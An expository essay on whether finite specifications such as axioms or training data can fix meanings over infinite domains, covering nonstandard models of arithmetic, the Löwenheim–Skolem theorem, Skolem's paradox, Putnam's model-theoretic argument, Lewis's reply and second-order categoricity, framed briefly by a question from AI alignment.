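# Whether finite specifications can fix what a learned model's concepts mean over infinite domains

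## What it means for a finite specification to fix a meaning

Every training set, rulebook, program and list of axioms is finite, but people often use them to convey concepts that have no such limit. There are infinitely many natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), "every" covers things that nobody has counted, and between any two points on a line there are always more. Logicians have argued since the early twentieth century about whether a finite text can fix the meaning of such a concept or always leaves room for a reading that its writers did not intend. The same question now arises in machine learning, where a network learns from a finite number of examples and then has to handle inputs that were not among them.

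This question has practical importance for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. An operator who tells a system never to delete a backup, or to check every payment, wants the instruction to hold in cases that no one listed. If the instruction and the system's training don't settle which cases "never" and "every" cover, the system could behave well in every case anyone tried and still interpret the instruction differently from the operator in other cases. It is disputed whether theorems about infinite sets bear on this worry. A system can also misinterpret "every payment" by leaving out refunds, which can happen even when the number of payments is finite.

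### Three kinds of finite specification

A finite specification is anything with a finite description that people use to fix a meaning. For most current AI systems, it consists largely of training data and an objective. The data are a finite set of examples, such as sentences with their translations. The objective is a formula that scores how much a network's outputs differ from the desired ones, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the score. The examples need not include the rule behind them. For instance, a network can learn to add from a table of sums without a definition of addition.

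Designers work this way partly because the alternative is hard. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, define a formalised specification as a program that takes any other program and returns whether that program meets the specification. They argue that nobody knows how to write one for a task such as translation or content recommendation, and they cite a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code. They add that people often disagree about what the specification should be, which they consider central to the alignment problem. Their definition is very demanding, because by Rice's theorem no program can correctly judge every other program on any non-trivial question about what it computes. Verification tools avoid this limit by accepting only some programs or by requiring a proof along with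 the code.

A description of a world is another kind of finite specification. It records what objects there are, how they are related and what rules govern them. Examples include a floor plan for a delivery robot, an engineer's design and a physicist's equations. In everyday speech, such a description is called a "model" of the thing it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* notes that logicians use the word almost the other way round. They call the description a theory and use "model" for whatever makes that theory true.

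Logicians have studied axioms more than any other kind of finite specification. Axioms are sentences in a precisely defined language, and there can be infinitely many of them if a finite rule generates the list. Bays (2023), in *B1.1 Logic Lecture 15*, gives the simple example of "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things", and so on. The rule can be written in one line, and only an infinite collection makes all the sentences true.

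### Theories, structures and models

A formal language starts from a small stock of symbols. To describe an ordering one symbol is enough, <, which we can read as "comes before". Variables, the equals sign and the words "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some" do the rest. A formal theory is a set of sentences in such a language (its axioms) with everything that follows from them. Three axioms give the theory of linear orderings:

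- Nothing comes before itself.
- Of any two different things, one comes before the other.
- If x comes before y and y comes before z, then x comes before z.

These sentences are neither true nor false until we specify what they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "He is killing all of them", which has no truth value until we know who "he" is and what "all of them" covers (here, the pigeons in one man's loft). For a formal language, a structure supplies this information. It consists of a domain, the collection of objects that "all" and "some" range over, and an interpretation of each symbol over that domain. A structure in which all the sentences of a theory are true is a model of the theory.

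The natural numbers in their usual order are a model of the three axioms. So are the integers, which run on without end in both directions. If the person who wrote the axioms had the natural numbers in mind, then the natural numbers are the intended model and the integers are an unintended one. One more axiom gets rid of the integers:

∃x ∀y (y = x ∨ x < y)

In words, there is some x such that every y is either x or comes after x. This is true of the natural numbers, where x is 0, and false of the integers.

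The even numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on still satisfy all four axioms, but this structure differs from the natural numbers only in which objects it contains. Pairing each natural number n with 2n matches the natural numbers one-to-one with the even numbers and keeps them in the same order. A pairing like this, which preserves everything the language has symbols for, is called an isomorphism, and two structures with an isomorphism between them are isomorphic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory* states that exactly the same sentences are true in isomorphic structures. No further axiom about < could therefore distinguish the natural numbers from the even ones.

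The objects need not be numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* notes that, as far as the logic is concerned, cats or hedgehogs could play the part of sets in a model of set theory. Many mathematicians are content with that. It is less satisfactory for a description of a world, which ought to be about one particular world, just as a floor plan ought to be about one building and not any building with the same layout.

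### Two kinds of "all" and two sizes of infinity

The axioms so far belong to first-order logic, where variables and the words "all" and "some" range only over the elements of the structure, not over sets of elements or functions on them (Kruckman, *Math 509 Lecture Notes*, 2025). Second-order logic adds "for all sets" and "for some set", or equivalently "for all properties". This addition matters when describing a line without gaps. The usual way to rule out gaps is to require that every set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and "every set" is a second-order phrase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), this axiom, together with the ordinary rules for adding, multiplying and ordering, describes the real numbers up to isomorphism.

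The real numbers are all the numbers that decimals can express, including decimals whose digits never end or repeat. The set of real numbers is called the continuum. The continuum and the set of natural numbers are both infinite, but they differ in size. Georg Cantor proposed in the 1870s that two sets have the same size when their members can be paired one to one. A set is countable if its members can in principle be listed so that each one appears at some finite place in the list. The even numbers, the integers and the fractions are all countable.

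Cantor's diagonal argument, which he published in 1891, shows that the continuum is not. Suppose somebody offers a list of all the endless sequences of 0s and 1s, beginning

0 0 0 0 …

1 1 1 1 …

0 1 0 1 …

Build a new sequence by going down the diagonal and changing each digit: take the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, the third digit of the third, and swap 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. The result begins 1 0 1. It differs from the nth sequence on the list at the nth place, whatever n is, and so it appears nowhere on the list. The same goes for any other list. If we put "0." in front of each sequence and read it as a decimal, different sequences give different real numbers, so no list contains all the real numbers either. An infinite set that nobody could list in this way is uncountable. (Cantor also conjectured that no infinite set of real numbers has a size in between,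 so that each is either countable or as large as the whole continuum. This is the continuum hypothesis.)

### Three things that "fixing" can demand

When people ask whether a specification fixes a meaning, they may be asking for any of three results:

- (a) It singles out one structure up to isomorphism. Logicians call a theory that does this categorical: all its models are isomorphic.
- (b) It settles the truth of every sentence in its language. Each sentence is either true in all the models or false in all of them.
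- (c) It settles what a system does on inputs it has not met.

Any specification that achieves (a) also achieves (b), since isomorphic structures agree on every sentence. The reverse does not hold, and orderings supply the standard counterexample. It uses the three axioms for a linear ordering, without the axiom about a least element, and adds three others: a third thing lies between any two things, something comes before each thing, and something comes after each thing. Bays writes all six as a single first-order sentence. The rational numbers (the fractions) and the real numbers both satisfy it, but they are not isomorphic, because the rationals are countable and the reals are not. The sentence therefore fails (a), but it achieves (b) because it settles every first-order sentence about <.

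The proof begins with Cantor's theorem that any two countable models of the six axioms are isomorphic. To build the isomorphism, we list the elements of each model and pair the first element on one list with any element on the other. We then alternate between the lists, each time pairing the earliest unpaired element with one in the other model that sits in the same position relative to the elements already paired. Such a partner always exists. If the element lies below everything paired so far, the other model has an element below everything paired there, because it has no lowest element. The same reasoning works at the top. If the element lies between two neighbouring paired elements, the axiom that a third element lies between any two provides a partner. Every element gets a partner after finitely many steps, and the finished pairing is an isomorphism.

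This procedure doesn't work for the real numbers because they are uncountable. But by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, some countable ordering satisfies exactly the same first-order sentences as the real numbers. That ordering satisfies the six axioms, so it is isomorphic to the rationals. The same first-order sentences about < are therefore true of the rationals and the reals. The same argument works for every other model of the axioms, as (b) requires.

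Of the two orderings, only the rationals have gaps. For example, the set of rationals whose square is less than 2 has rational upper bounds but no least one, because √2 is not a fraction. Bays concludes that no set of first-order sentences about < has exactly the gapless orderings as its models.

Whether a specification meets demand (b) depends on the language. If we add symbols for plus and times, the first-order sentence "some number multiplied by itself gives 1 + 1" separates the two structures, because it is true of the reals and false of the rationals. In 1930 Alfred Tarski described all the first-order truths about the reals in this language, but even the complete set does not meet (a). The real numbers that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients satisfy all the same truths, yet they are countable, unlike the full set of reals. For the natural numbers with plus and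 times, even (b) cannot be met, because Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no list of first-order axioms that a program could generate settles every sentence about them.

Demand (c) is about behaviour, and it can succeed where (b) fails. Write S(x) for the number after x and consider two equations:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The equations x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) is the successor of y, settle every sum of two natural numbers. Finding 2 + 3, for example, takes three applications of the second equation and one of the first. A machine that follows the equations can add numbers of any length, including numbers nobody has written down. But the equations don't determine whether x + y always equals y + x. Suppose we add two objects, p and q, to the natural numbers, and each is its own successor. Let x + p be q and x + q be p for every x, and let adding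 a natural number to p or q leave it unchanged. Both equations still hold, but p + q is p while q + p is q.

Software engineers who write specifications as lists of equations exclude such unintended cases by convention. They take the system they require to be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the initial model, which is the model, unique up to isomorphism, that has exactly one structure-preserving map into each of the others. For the two equations, the initial model is the ordinary natural numbers. However, this convention is not one of the equations, and the language of the equations cannot refer to all of their models.

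Once a network is trained, its weights and the program that runs them determine an output for every input it accepts, apart from any randomness its designers build in. For (c), the open question is whether the data and the objective determined those outputs, or whether training could equally well have produced a network that matched this one on the examples but behaved differently elsewhere. A theory that meets (a) or (b) does not settle this, because a list of axioms does not by itself make a machine follow them.

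### Six views

Thoralf Skolem in the 1920s, and later Hilary Putnam, argued that no list of first-order axioms singles out an infinite domain, because such a list always has other models that its writers did not intend. Defenders of second-order logic reply that this is a limit of first-order language, and that axioms about all sets or all properties do single out the natural numbers and the continuum. Others argue that a program must be able to carry out arithmetic, and that only the ordinary natural numbers meet this requirement. A separate argument, based on learning, is that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so training data do not determine the learned rule. Some philosophers and learning theorists respond that something besides the data determines it, such as the simplicity of one rule, the causal links between words and things, or the way a community uses its words.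 A final view is that once the finite rules, proofs and practices are in place, there is no further infinite meaning to fix.

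## The view that no list of axioms singles out an infinite domain

The two equations for addition allow stray objects such as p and q, for which p + q and q + p differ. We can try to exclude all such objects by adding axioms. Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, excludes many of them. Its axioms include those two equations, two similar ones for multiplication, and the principles that 0 is not the successor of anything and that different numbers have different successors. It also has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that a formula in the language can express. By each of these axioms, if 0 has the property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. Using induction, we can prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y, which rules out p and q.

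In the 1930s Skolem showed that other stray objects remain, and that no first-order axioms will remove them all, however many we add.

### A number above all the others

The quickest proof uses the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a list of first-order sentences has a model, then the whole list has a model. This follows from the completeness theorem, which Gödel proved in 1930 and by which any list of first-order sentences has a model unless we can derive a contradiction from it. A derivation uses only finitely many sentences, so if we could derive a contradiction from the whole list, we could derive it from a finite part, and that part would have no model.

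A model of Peano arithmetic with an extra number now takes four steps.

1. Add a new name, c, to the language, and add the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, one for each natural number.
2. Take any finite part of this enlarged list. It contains only finitely many of the new axioms, so there is a largest number in them, say 1,000. The ordinary natural numbers make everything in this part true if c stands for 1,001.
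3. By compactness, the whole list has a model.
4. In that model c stands for something above 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Now drop the name c from the language. The object is still there, and the structure is still a model of Peano arithmetic.

Logicians call such an object a nonstandard number, and a model that contains one must contain others. Peano arithmetic proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so the model also contains c − 1, c − 2 and so on. None of these is an ordinary number, because c would then be one too. The axioms also prove that every number is even or odd, so either c or c − 1 has a half, which is larger than every ordinary number but far below c. In a countable model of this kind, the ordinary numbers come first, followed by copies of the integers. There is no first or last copy, and between any two copies there is another.

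The induction axioms do not rule out c. The property "can be reached from 0 by repeatedly adding 1" holds for 0, passes from each number to the next, and fails for c, so an induction axiom for it would be false in this model. But there are induction axioms only for properties that a formula can express, and all of them are true in the model. So no formula expresses this property in the model.

Adding more first-order axioms does not close the gap either. Suppose we replace Peano's axioms with all the first-order truths about the natural numbers, a list no program could generate. The ordinary numbers, with c standing for a large enough one, still satisfy every finite part of the enlarged list, so the same four steps give a nonstandard model. Exactly the same first-order sentences of arithmetic are true in this model as in the ordinary numbers.

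With Peano's axioms alone, the structures can also differ in which sentences are true. If we use numbers as codes for formulas and proofs, we can write a sentence of arithmetic which means that some number codes a proof of a contradiction from Peano's axioms. If the axioms are consistent, no ordinary number codes such a proof, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem we cannot prove this from the axioms, so the sentence is true in some nonstandard model. The code in that model is a nonstandard number, for a "proof" that nobody could write out, so "some number" there covers things that the people who wrote the axioms did not mean.

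### The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem

First-order axioms do no better at fixing how many objects an infinite domain contains. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim proved that a first-order sentence with a model has a countable one, and in 1922 Skolem extended the result to whole collections of sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in its entry on Skolem's paradox. Logicians now state the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in two halves. For a language with countably many symbols, they are:

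- Downward: every infinite structure contains a countable structure in which exactly the same first-order sentences are true.
- Upward: a theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size.

To prove the downward half, we start with any countable set of objects from the large structure and add whatever objects are needed to keep its "some" sentences true. For example, if a and b are in the set and the large structure has an object between them, we add one such object, called a witness. We do the same for every formula and every finite choice of objects from the set. There are countably many of each, so we add only countably many witnesses. The new objects may need witnesses of their own, so we repeat the process without end.

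Let A be the set of everything collected over all the rounds, which is countable. Any claim of the form "there is some y such that ..." about objects in A mentions only finitely many of them, all of which were present after some finite round. If the large structure had a witness, the next round added one to A. So A agrees with the large structure about every claim with "some", and also about every claim with "all", because "all" means "not some not".

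The upward half also uses compactness. We add as many new names as we like, even uncountably many, with axioms that no two name the same object. Any finite part of these axioms can be made true in the infinite model we started with, so the whole list has a model with at least as many objects as names. The downward construction, which also works for larger infinite sizes, then trims the model to exactly the size we want. Together, the halves imply that no first-order theory with an infinite model is categorical.

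### The real numbers without π

For the real numbers with +, × and <, one such countable structure is the real algebraic numbers, which are the reals that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. They are countable because each polynomial is determined by a finite list of whole numbers and, unless these are all 0, has finitely many solutions. Most real numbers are therefore not algebraic. √2 is algebraic because it solves x² − 2 = 0, but Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is not.

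Tarski proved that the real algebraic numbers satisfy the same first-order sentences as all the reals by giving a procedure that removes the quantifiers "all" and "some" from any formula, one at a time. For example, "some x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c, which has no quantifier. The procedure relies only on facts that hold in both structures, such as that every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a solution. It reduces a complete sentence to a comparison between particular whole numbers, such as 0 < 1. This comparison has the same truth value in both structures because both contain the whole numbers.

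The algebraic numbers have gaps. For example, those smaller than π have algebraic upper bounds but no least one. A first-order axiom could rule out this gap only if some formula defined the set of algebraic numbers below π. No formula does, because every set that a formula defines here consists of finitely many points and intervals with algebraic endpoints.

A richer language would rule out this particular countable structure. With a symbol for the sine function, we can state that some number between 3 and 4 has sine 0. The only such number in the reals is π, which this structure lacks. However, the downward theorem applies to the richer language too, and it yields another countable structure that contains π and satisfies all the first-order truths about +, ×, < and sine.

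### Skolem's paradox

The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are first-order, so if they have any model, they have a countable one. But we can also use them to prove Cantor's theorem that the real numbers are uncountable. A countable model of ZFC must therefore make it true that there is an uncountable set, which seems contradictory.

Let M be a countable model of set theory whose objects are sets, with all their members also in M, and in which "is a member of" has its usual meaning. Some object R in M serves as the set of all real numbers. R has only countably many members, so there is a pairing that matches them one to one with the natural numbers. In set theory, a pairing is a set, and "R is uncountable" abbreviates "there is no pairing between R and the natural numbers". Inside M, "there is no" ranges only over M's objects, so the sentence is true there because every such pairing lies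 outside M. Putnam (1980) says in *Models and Reality* that R is uncountable only in a relative sense.

The other axioms also guarantee less when applied within M. For example, one axiom gives every set a power set, the set of all its subsets. In M, this guarantees only a set of the subsets that are in M, so R contains only the real numbers that are in M. There is therefore no contradiction. Skolem himself gave essentially this explanation in 1922, so few mathematicians have worried about the apparent contradiction.

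Some notions keep their meaning from one model to another. In any model of the axioms, an object satisfies the formula for "has exactly seventeen members" only if exactly seventeen objects in the model bear the membership relation to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, first-order models first fail to capture size at the line between countable and uncountable. Skolem concluded that notions such as "uncountable" are relative to a choice of axioms. The theorem alone does not establish this, because someone who believes that sets exist independently of the axioms can call M an unintended model and reject Skolem's conclusion.

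### From axioms to everything people say and measure

Putnam asked what entitles anyone to call M unintended. He writes, "if axioms cannot capture the 'intuitive notion of a set', what possibly could?" The natural answer is our understanding, which Putnam argues must come down to how we use the language, unless the mind has some unexplained power of perceiving sets. He divides that use into theoretical constraints, which are all the principles we accept, from set theory to physics, and operational constraints, which are the results of observation and measurement.

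The downward theorem applies to a first-order statement of all our beliefs, so the theoretical constraints admit a countable model. Adding measurements doesn't change this. Even if we could measure countably many physical quantities, to any fractional degree of accuracy, at every point of space and time with rational coordinates, we would have only countably many facts. We can include everything they mention in the set from which the downward construction starts, and the resulting countable model will agree with every measurement.

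Putnam considers the objection that we could have had uncountably many results, because a detector might have stood any real number of centimetres to the left. He replies that we could know the size of the shift only to some rational approximation, so only countably many facts are knowable.

Such a model provably exists if the whole body of belief has any model. The rest of the argument is philosophical. It assumes that use consists only of these two kinds of constraint, that a first-order theory can express the principles we accept, and that all models that fit both kinds of constraint have an equal claim to be the intended one. Defenders of second-order axioms deny that first-order language is enough to express those principles.

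A mathematician who wants to know which sentences are true can accept all this and lose nothing if the different models make the same sentences true. Putnam therefore tried to show that the truth of particular sentences is also at stake, using the axiom V = L, which Gödel put forward in 1938. It says that every set is constructible, meaning that it appears at some stage of a process in which each stage contains only sets that formulas can define from the earlier ones. Gödel proved that adding V = L to the usual axioms cannot introduce a contradiction, but he later came to think the axiom is false, and many set theorists agree. The axiom has consequences beyond constructibility, including the continuum hypothesis.

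Putnam's theorem is that for any countable set of real numbers, some model of set theory with V = L contains all of them and has the ordinary natural numbers. Real numbers can encode every measurement in the previous argument, so some model with V = L matches every measurement, even if some of the encoded numbers are "really" not constructible. In that case, the model's construction stages include an infinite descending sequence, but no such sequence is a set in the model. Gödel believed that V = L is false in reality. If only theory and measurement fix the meaning of "set", and the principles we accept don't already decide whether V = L, then there is no fact that could make his belief correct.

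The philosopher Timothy Bays, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the paradox, objected to this mathematics in 2001. Putnam's proof applies the downward theorem to the whole universe of constructible sets. Standard set theory does not allow this, because that universe is too large to be a set. If ZFC is consistent, it also cannot prove Putnam's result. The result implies that set theory has a model, and hence that its axioms are consistent, which ZFC then cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem.

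Putnam could get the theorem by assuming more, for example that there is an inaccessible cardinal, a size so large that the sets built up below it form a model of ZFC. But anyone who accepts this extra axiom would want the model to satisfy it too, and the model that the theorem provides might not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Button replied in 2011 that even very weak theories prove "if ZFC is consistent, then it has a countable model". Anyone who works with ZFC has to suppose that it is consistent, so this result is enough for several versions of Putnam's argument, although not for the proof he published.

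Bays and others also object to how Putnam treats the word "finite". He needs it to have a definite meaning, because formulas and proofs are finite strings and his models must have the ordinary natural numbers. Yet he does not let his opponents use it to say what makes a model intended. For the natural numbers, this seems to me the more damaging objection. The four steps that produced c depend on the difference between a finite part of a list and the whole list. If "finite" has a fixed meaning, we can say that the numbers we intended are those we reach from 0 in finitely many steps, and c is not one of them.

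### Truth made easy

Putnam begins with sets, then argues that no scientific term has a fixed reference if only theory and observation can fix it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out the argument step by step. It starts by supposing that scientists have a consistent first-order theory that passes every conceivable test, and that both the theory and the world are infinite.

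Because the theory is consistent, it has a model. By the upward half of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, it has one with exactly as many objects as the world. We can pair the objects in this model one-to-one with the objects in the world, and let every word apply to the world's objects just as it applied to their partners. The theory is then true of the world. To keep the observations right, Putnam arranges the model so that the terms for observable things stand for those very things, and words such as "red" and "touches" apply to them correctly, so only the unobservable things can be reassigned.

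He concludes that we cannot make sense of the idea that such a theory might still be false. To do so, we would have to explain why this interpretation is wrong even though it fits everything we believe and everything we could observe.

Putnam extends the point to the mind viewed as a computer, the standard picture in cognitive psychology at the time. On this view, the brain computes in an internal language, and its understanding of that language is a program. But a program refers only to what is inside the computer, so Putnam concludes that neither the brain's initial program nor the theories it develops later would determine which external things its symbols stand for.

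### Swapping cats and dogs

Near the end of *Models and Reality*, Putnam mentions an interpretation in which "cat" stands for dogs and "dog" for cats, with every other word adjusted to match. For example, suppose a small world contains only a cat called Tibbles, a dog called Rex and a mat, with Tibbles on the mat and Rex barking. We can exchange Tibbles and Rex throughout the interpretation while leaving the animals themselves where they are.

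| Expression | Usual interpretation | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | Tibbles | Rex |
| "dog" | Rex | Tibbles |
| "mat" | the mat | the mat |
| "barks" | Rex | Tibbles |
| "x is on y" | x is Tibbles, y is the mat | x is Rex, y is the mat |

"A cat is on a mat" is true on the usual interpretation because Tibbles is a cat on a mat. After the exchange, it is true because Rex falls under "cat" and the pair of Rex and the mat falls under "is on". "A dog is on a mat" is false on both interpretations, and "every dog barks" is true on both. Every other sentence built from these words also keeps its truth value, because the exchange is an isomorphism between the two interpretations, and the same sentences are true in isomorphic structures.

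This is an easy theorem, and it does not depend on the domain being infinite. A single first-order sentence can completely describe a finite world with a few predicates, up to isomorphism, which no first-order axioms can do for the natural numbers. But neither that sentence nor a second-order one distinguishes between the two columns of the table. So if the permutation shows that the words have no fixed reference, it shows this for "cat" as much as for "number".

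If observation fixes how words apply to visible things, as Putnam assumes in his argument about scientific theories, the right-hand column is excluded because nobody uses "is on" that way. He therefore repeats the argument but assumes that observation settles only what sensations we have. Even "cat" and "dog" then have different interpretations in different intended models.

### "Just more theory"

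Many philosophers reply that causation determines what words refer to. Tibbles and other cats have caused people to use the word "cat" in a way that dogs have not. Putnam answers that adding a causal theory of reference to our other beliefs is "just adding more theory". In the small world, we could add the sentence "things that fall under 'cat' cause us to say 'cat'". But "cause" also has to be interpreted, and the exchange applies to it too. If "x causes y" used to hold between Tibbles and our utterances of "cat", it now holds between Rex and those utterances, so the added sentence remains true. Putnam treats any other proposal in the same way. If someone requires that an intended model of set theory have no endless descents, Putnam adds that requirement to the axioms in first-order form and looks for a model of the longer list.

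In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis argues that this answer misunderstands what a constraint is. If C is a condition on interpretations, such as a causal one, an intended interpretation has to meet C, which is different from making the sentences that describe C true. In the example, the causal theory requires that cats actually cause our uses of "cat". After the exchange, the sentence about causes is still true, but only because "cause" no longer stands for causing. The interpretation assigns "cat" to Rex, who did not cause those uses, so the condition excludes it. Lewis credits Michael Devitt with making the point earlier, in defence of a causal account.

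Putnam thinks the reply begs the question because it assumes that words like "cause" have a definite reference, which is the point in dispute. Lewis accepts that an opponent can repeat the challenge whatever words one uses in response, but he denies that this shows the response to be false. The account could be correct, and the constraint it describes could give its own words a definite reference.

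I think Lewis is right about this. The theorems show that any consistent theory has many interpretations that make it true, as long as there are enough objects. They leave open whether making the theory true is the only condition on an interpretation. Lewis points out that the argument needs hardly any model theory, and that it would make almost any consistent theory true, not only an ideal one. He takes that result to be plainly absurd, and concludes that there must be some further constraint, whether or not anyone can say what it is. (His own preference is for one that favours natural groupings of things.)

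Putnam rejected the view that words refer to nothing in particular. He thought it rested on the mistake of supposing that people could know fully how to use a language and still need to find an interpretation for it. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can", he wrote, so he explained understanding in terms of people's ability to verify sentences.

Lewis's reply helps less with numbers and sets than with cats. It shows that a further constraint is possible, and for cats an obvious candidate is their effect on our eyes and ears. Numbers and sets have no such effects, and Putnam asks what brain process could count as perceiving one. Anyone who thinks that "natural number" excludes c, or that "real number" applies to uncountably many things, has to find the constraint elsewhere.

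## The view that a stronger logic singles it out

Defenders of second-order logic find the missing constraint in the word "all". The induction axioms of Peano arithmetic cover only the properties that a formula can express, which is how the nonstandard number c survives. In second-order logic, a single axiom covers every set of numbers, whether or not any formula describes it:

∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(S(y)))) → ∀y X(y))

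By the induction axiom, any set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this axiom needs only two others to describe the natural numbers up to isomorphism: 0 is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors.

### Dedekind's proof

Richard Dedekind proved this in 1888. In any structure that contains c along with 0, 1, 2 and so on, the set X of ordinary numbers contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but not c. The induction axiom is therefore false in this structure, so the structure is not a model.

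Dedekind could pick out the set X without the phrase "finitely many steps". He called a set a chain if it contains the successor of each of its members, and he took the numbers to be whatever belongs to every chain that contains 0. He offered this definition as the way to keep out "alien intruders" such as c. *The descriptive use of logic in mathematics* (2014), a blog post on the history of these axioms, defends his claim. The definition replaces "finite" with "every set", so what counts as a number now depends on what "every set" covers.

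We still have to show that any two models are isomorphic. Let their zeros be 0 and 0′ and their successor functions S and S′. We want to pair 0 with 0′, 1 with 1′ and so on, but again the definition can't use "and so on". Consider every relation that meets two conditions: it pairs 0 with 0′, and whenever it pairs x with y, it also pairs S(x) with S′(y). Let R be the set of pairs that all these relations share. R is then the smallest relation that meets both conditions. We now show by induction that each x in the first model has exactly one partner under R.

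1. 0 has the partner 0′. If it had another, we could delete that pair, because 0 is not a successor and so neither condition requires it. But then R would not be the smallest such relation.
2. Suppose x has exactly one partner, y. Then S(x) has the partner S′(y). If it had another, we could delete that pair as well, because x is the only element with the successor S(x), and y is its only partner.
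3. The set of elements with exactly one partner therefore contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. By the induction axiom, it contains every element of the first model.

By the same argument in the other direction, each element of the second model has exactly one partner in the first, so R is an isomorphism. R also preserves addition and multiplication, because the usual equations for each operation determine all its values, starting from 0.

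### The real numbers and the sets

A similar theorem holds for the real numbers. A complete ordered field is a structure that obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic and order together with the least-upper-bound axiom, and all complete ordered fields are isomorphic.

To prove this, we first show that no element lies above all the whole numbers. If one did, the whole numbers would have a least upper bound, b. Since b − 1 is smaller, some whole number n exceeds it, and then n + 1 exceeds b, which is impossible. So a fraction lies between any two elements, and the fractions below an element identify it. By completeness, an element fills every gap in the fractions. We can therefore match the elements of two complete ordered fields by pairing those that have the same fractions below them. The real algebraic numbers, which satisfied all the first-order axioms, are not complete because none of them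 fills the gap at π.

For set theory, Ernst Zermelo proved a weaker result in 1930. Set theorists picture the sets as built in stages, where each stage adds every subset of the one before. If two models agree on one stage, and "every subset" means every subset in both, they agree on the next stage as well. They can differ only in how many stages they have. In the statement that Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, give of the theorem, any two full models of second-order ZFC are isomorphic unless one is isomorphic to an initial segment of the other. ("Full" means that "all sets" covers every subset of the domain.)

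Logicians call this quasi-categoricity. The philosopher Daniel Isaacson accepts the shortfall and concludes that the universe of sets is always partial and can always be extended. Button and Walsh think it more natural to conclude that the theorem gives us a grasp of many hierarchies of sets rather than one.

### An answer that nobody can read off

Zermelo's theorem bears on the continuum hypothesis, Cantor's claim that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the first-order axioms of ZFC, if consistent, neither prove nor refute the hypothesis.

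Gödel's half of the result, published in 1940, uses the universe of constructible sets. Aaronson (2020), in *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, explains that Gödel counted the real numbers in this universe instead of checking its sets one by one for an intermediate size. He found that there are ℵ₁ real numbers, where ℵ₁ is the next infinite size after the countable one, so no size lies in between.

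In 1963 Cohen built a model in which the hypothesis is false. He started from a countable model in which every set is constructible and added real numbers to it. Almost all real numbers were available to add, because a countable model leaves out almost all of them. He added enough for the enlarged model to contain ℵ₂ real numbers, where ℵ₂ is the size after ℵ₁. The ℵ₁ original real numbers then form a set of intermediate size. The difficulty is choosing the new numbers so that the axioms of ZFC stay true and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ remain different sizes within the model, which Cohen did with a method called forcing. Aaronson stresses that the result concerns finite proofs. Anyone who found a proof or a refutation of the hypothesis from ZFC could convert it into a proof that ZFC is inconsistent.

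In 1967 Georg Kreisel pointed out that second-order ZFC settles the continuum hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns only sets of real numbers and the pairings between them, all of which appear a few stages after the natural numbers. All full models share those stages, so the hypothesis is either true in all of them or false in all of them. Either it or its negation is therefore a consequence of the second-order axioms. But we cannot tell which, because we can derive neither with the usual rules of proof for second-order logic.

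The continuum hypothesis differs from Gödel's unprovable sentences. If we trust a theory enough to use it, we already think the sentence expressing its consistency is true, even though the theory can't prove it. Aaronson notes that the continuum hypothesis and its negation both have defenders, as well as models that could plausibly be rough descriptions of mathematical reality.

Kreisel's argument also relies on the phrase whose meaning is most in doubt, "all sets of natural numbers". Gödel's and Cohen's models contain different sets of natural numbers, so to ask which model we mean is to ask what that phrase covers. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) traces the problem to defining full models with free use of the power set operation, which collects all the subsets of a set. Andrzej Mostowski, writing in the same year as Kreisel, compared set theory to group theory,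 whose axioms are meant to have many different models.

### When "all sets" covers fewer sets

In 1950 Leon Henkin gave second-order logic another semantics. A Henkin model has a domain of objects and a collection of sets of those objects, and "all sets" means all sets in that collection. The collection need not include every subset of the domain. It need only satisfy the axioms of second-order logic, chiefly the comprehension axioms, which guarantee a set for each property that a formula can express.

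Henkin proved that a list of second-order sentences has a Henkin model unless we can derive a contradiction from it. Compactness therefore holds on this reading, and the four steps that produced c work as before. They give a Henkin model of second-order Peano arithmetic in which c is above all the ordinary numbers. In Dedekind's argument we let X be the set of ordinary numbers, but this model's collection of sets does not include that set. The induction axiom is true in the model because the collection leaves out that set and every other set that would make the axiom false. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem also holds on this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a second-order theory in a countable vocabulary has an infinite Henkin model, it has Henkin models of every infinite size.

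If a defender insists that "all sets" means all of them, the sceptic will ask what makes it mean that. Putnam argued that using second-order symbols does not exclude Henkin models, so the defender must credit the mind with "special powers" of grasping second-order notions. Button and Walsh point out that the distinction between full and Henkin models is itself abstract mathematics, and Dedekind's theorem was supposed to explain how we grasp such things. Väänänen also concludes, in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?* (2012), that it is very hard to see any real difference between second-order logic and set theory as foundations for mathematics.

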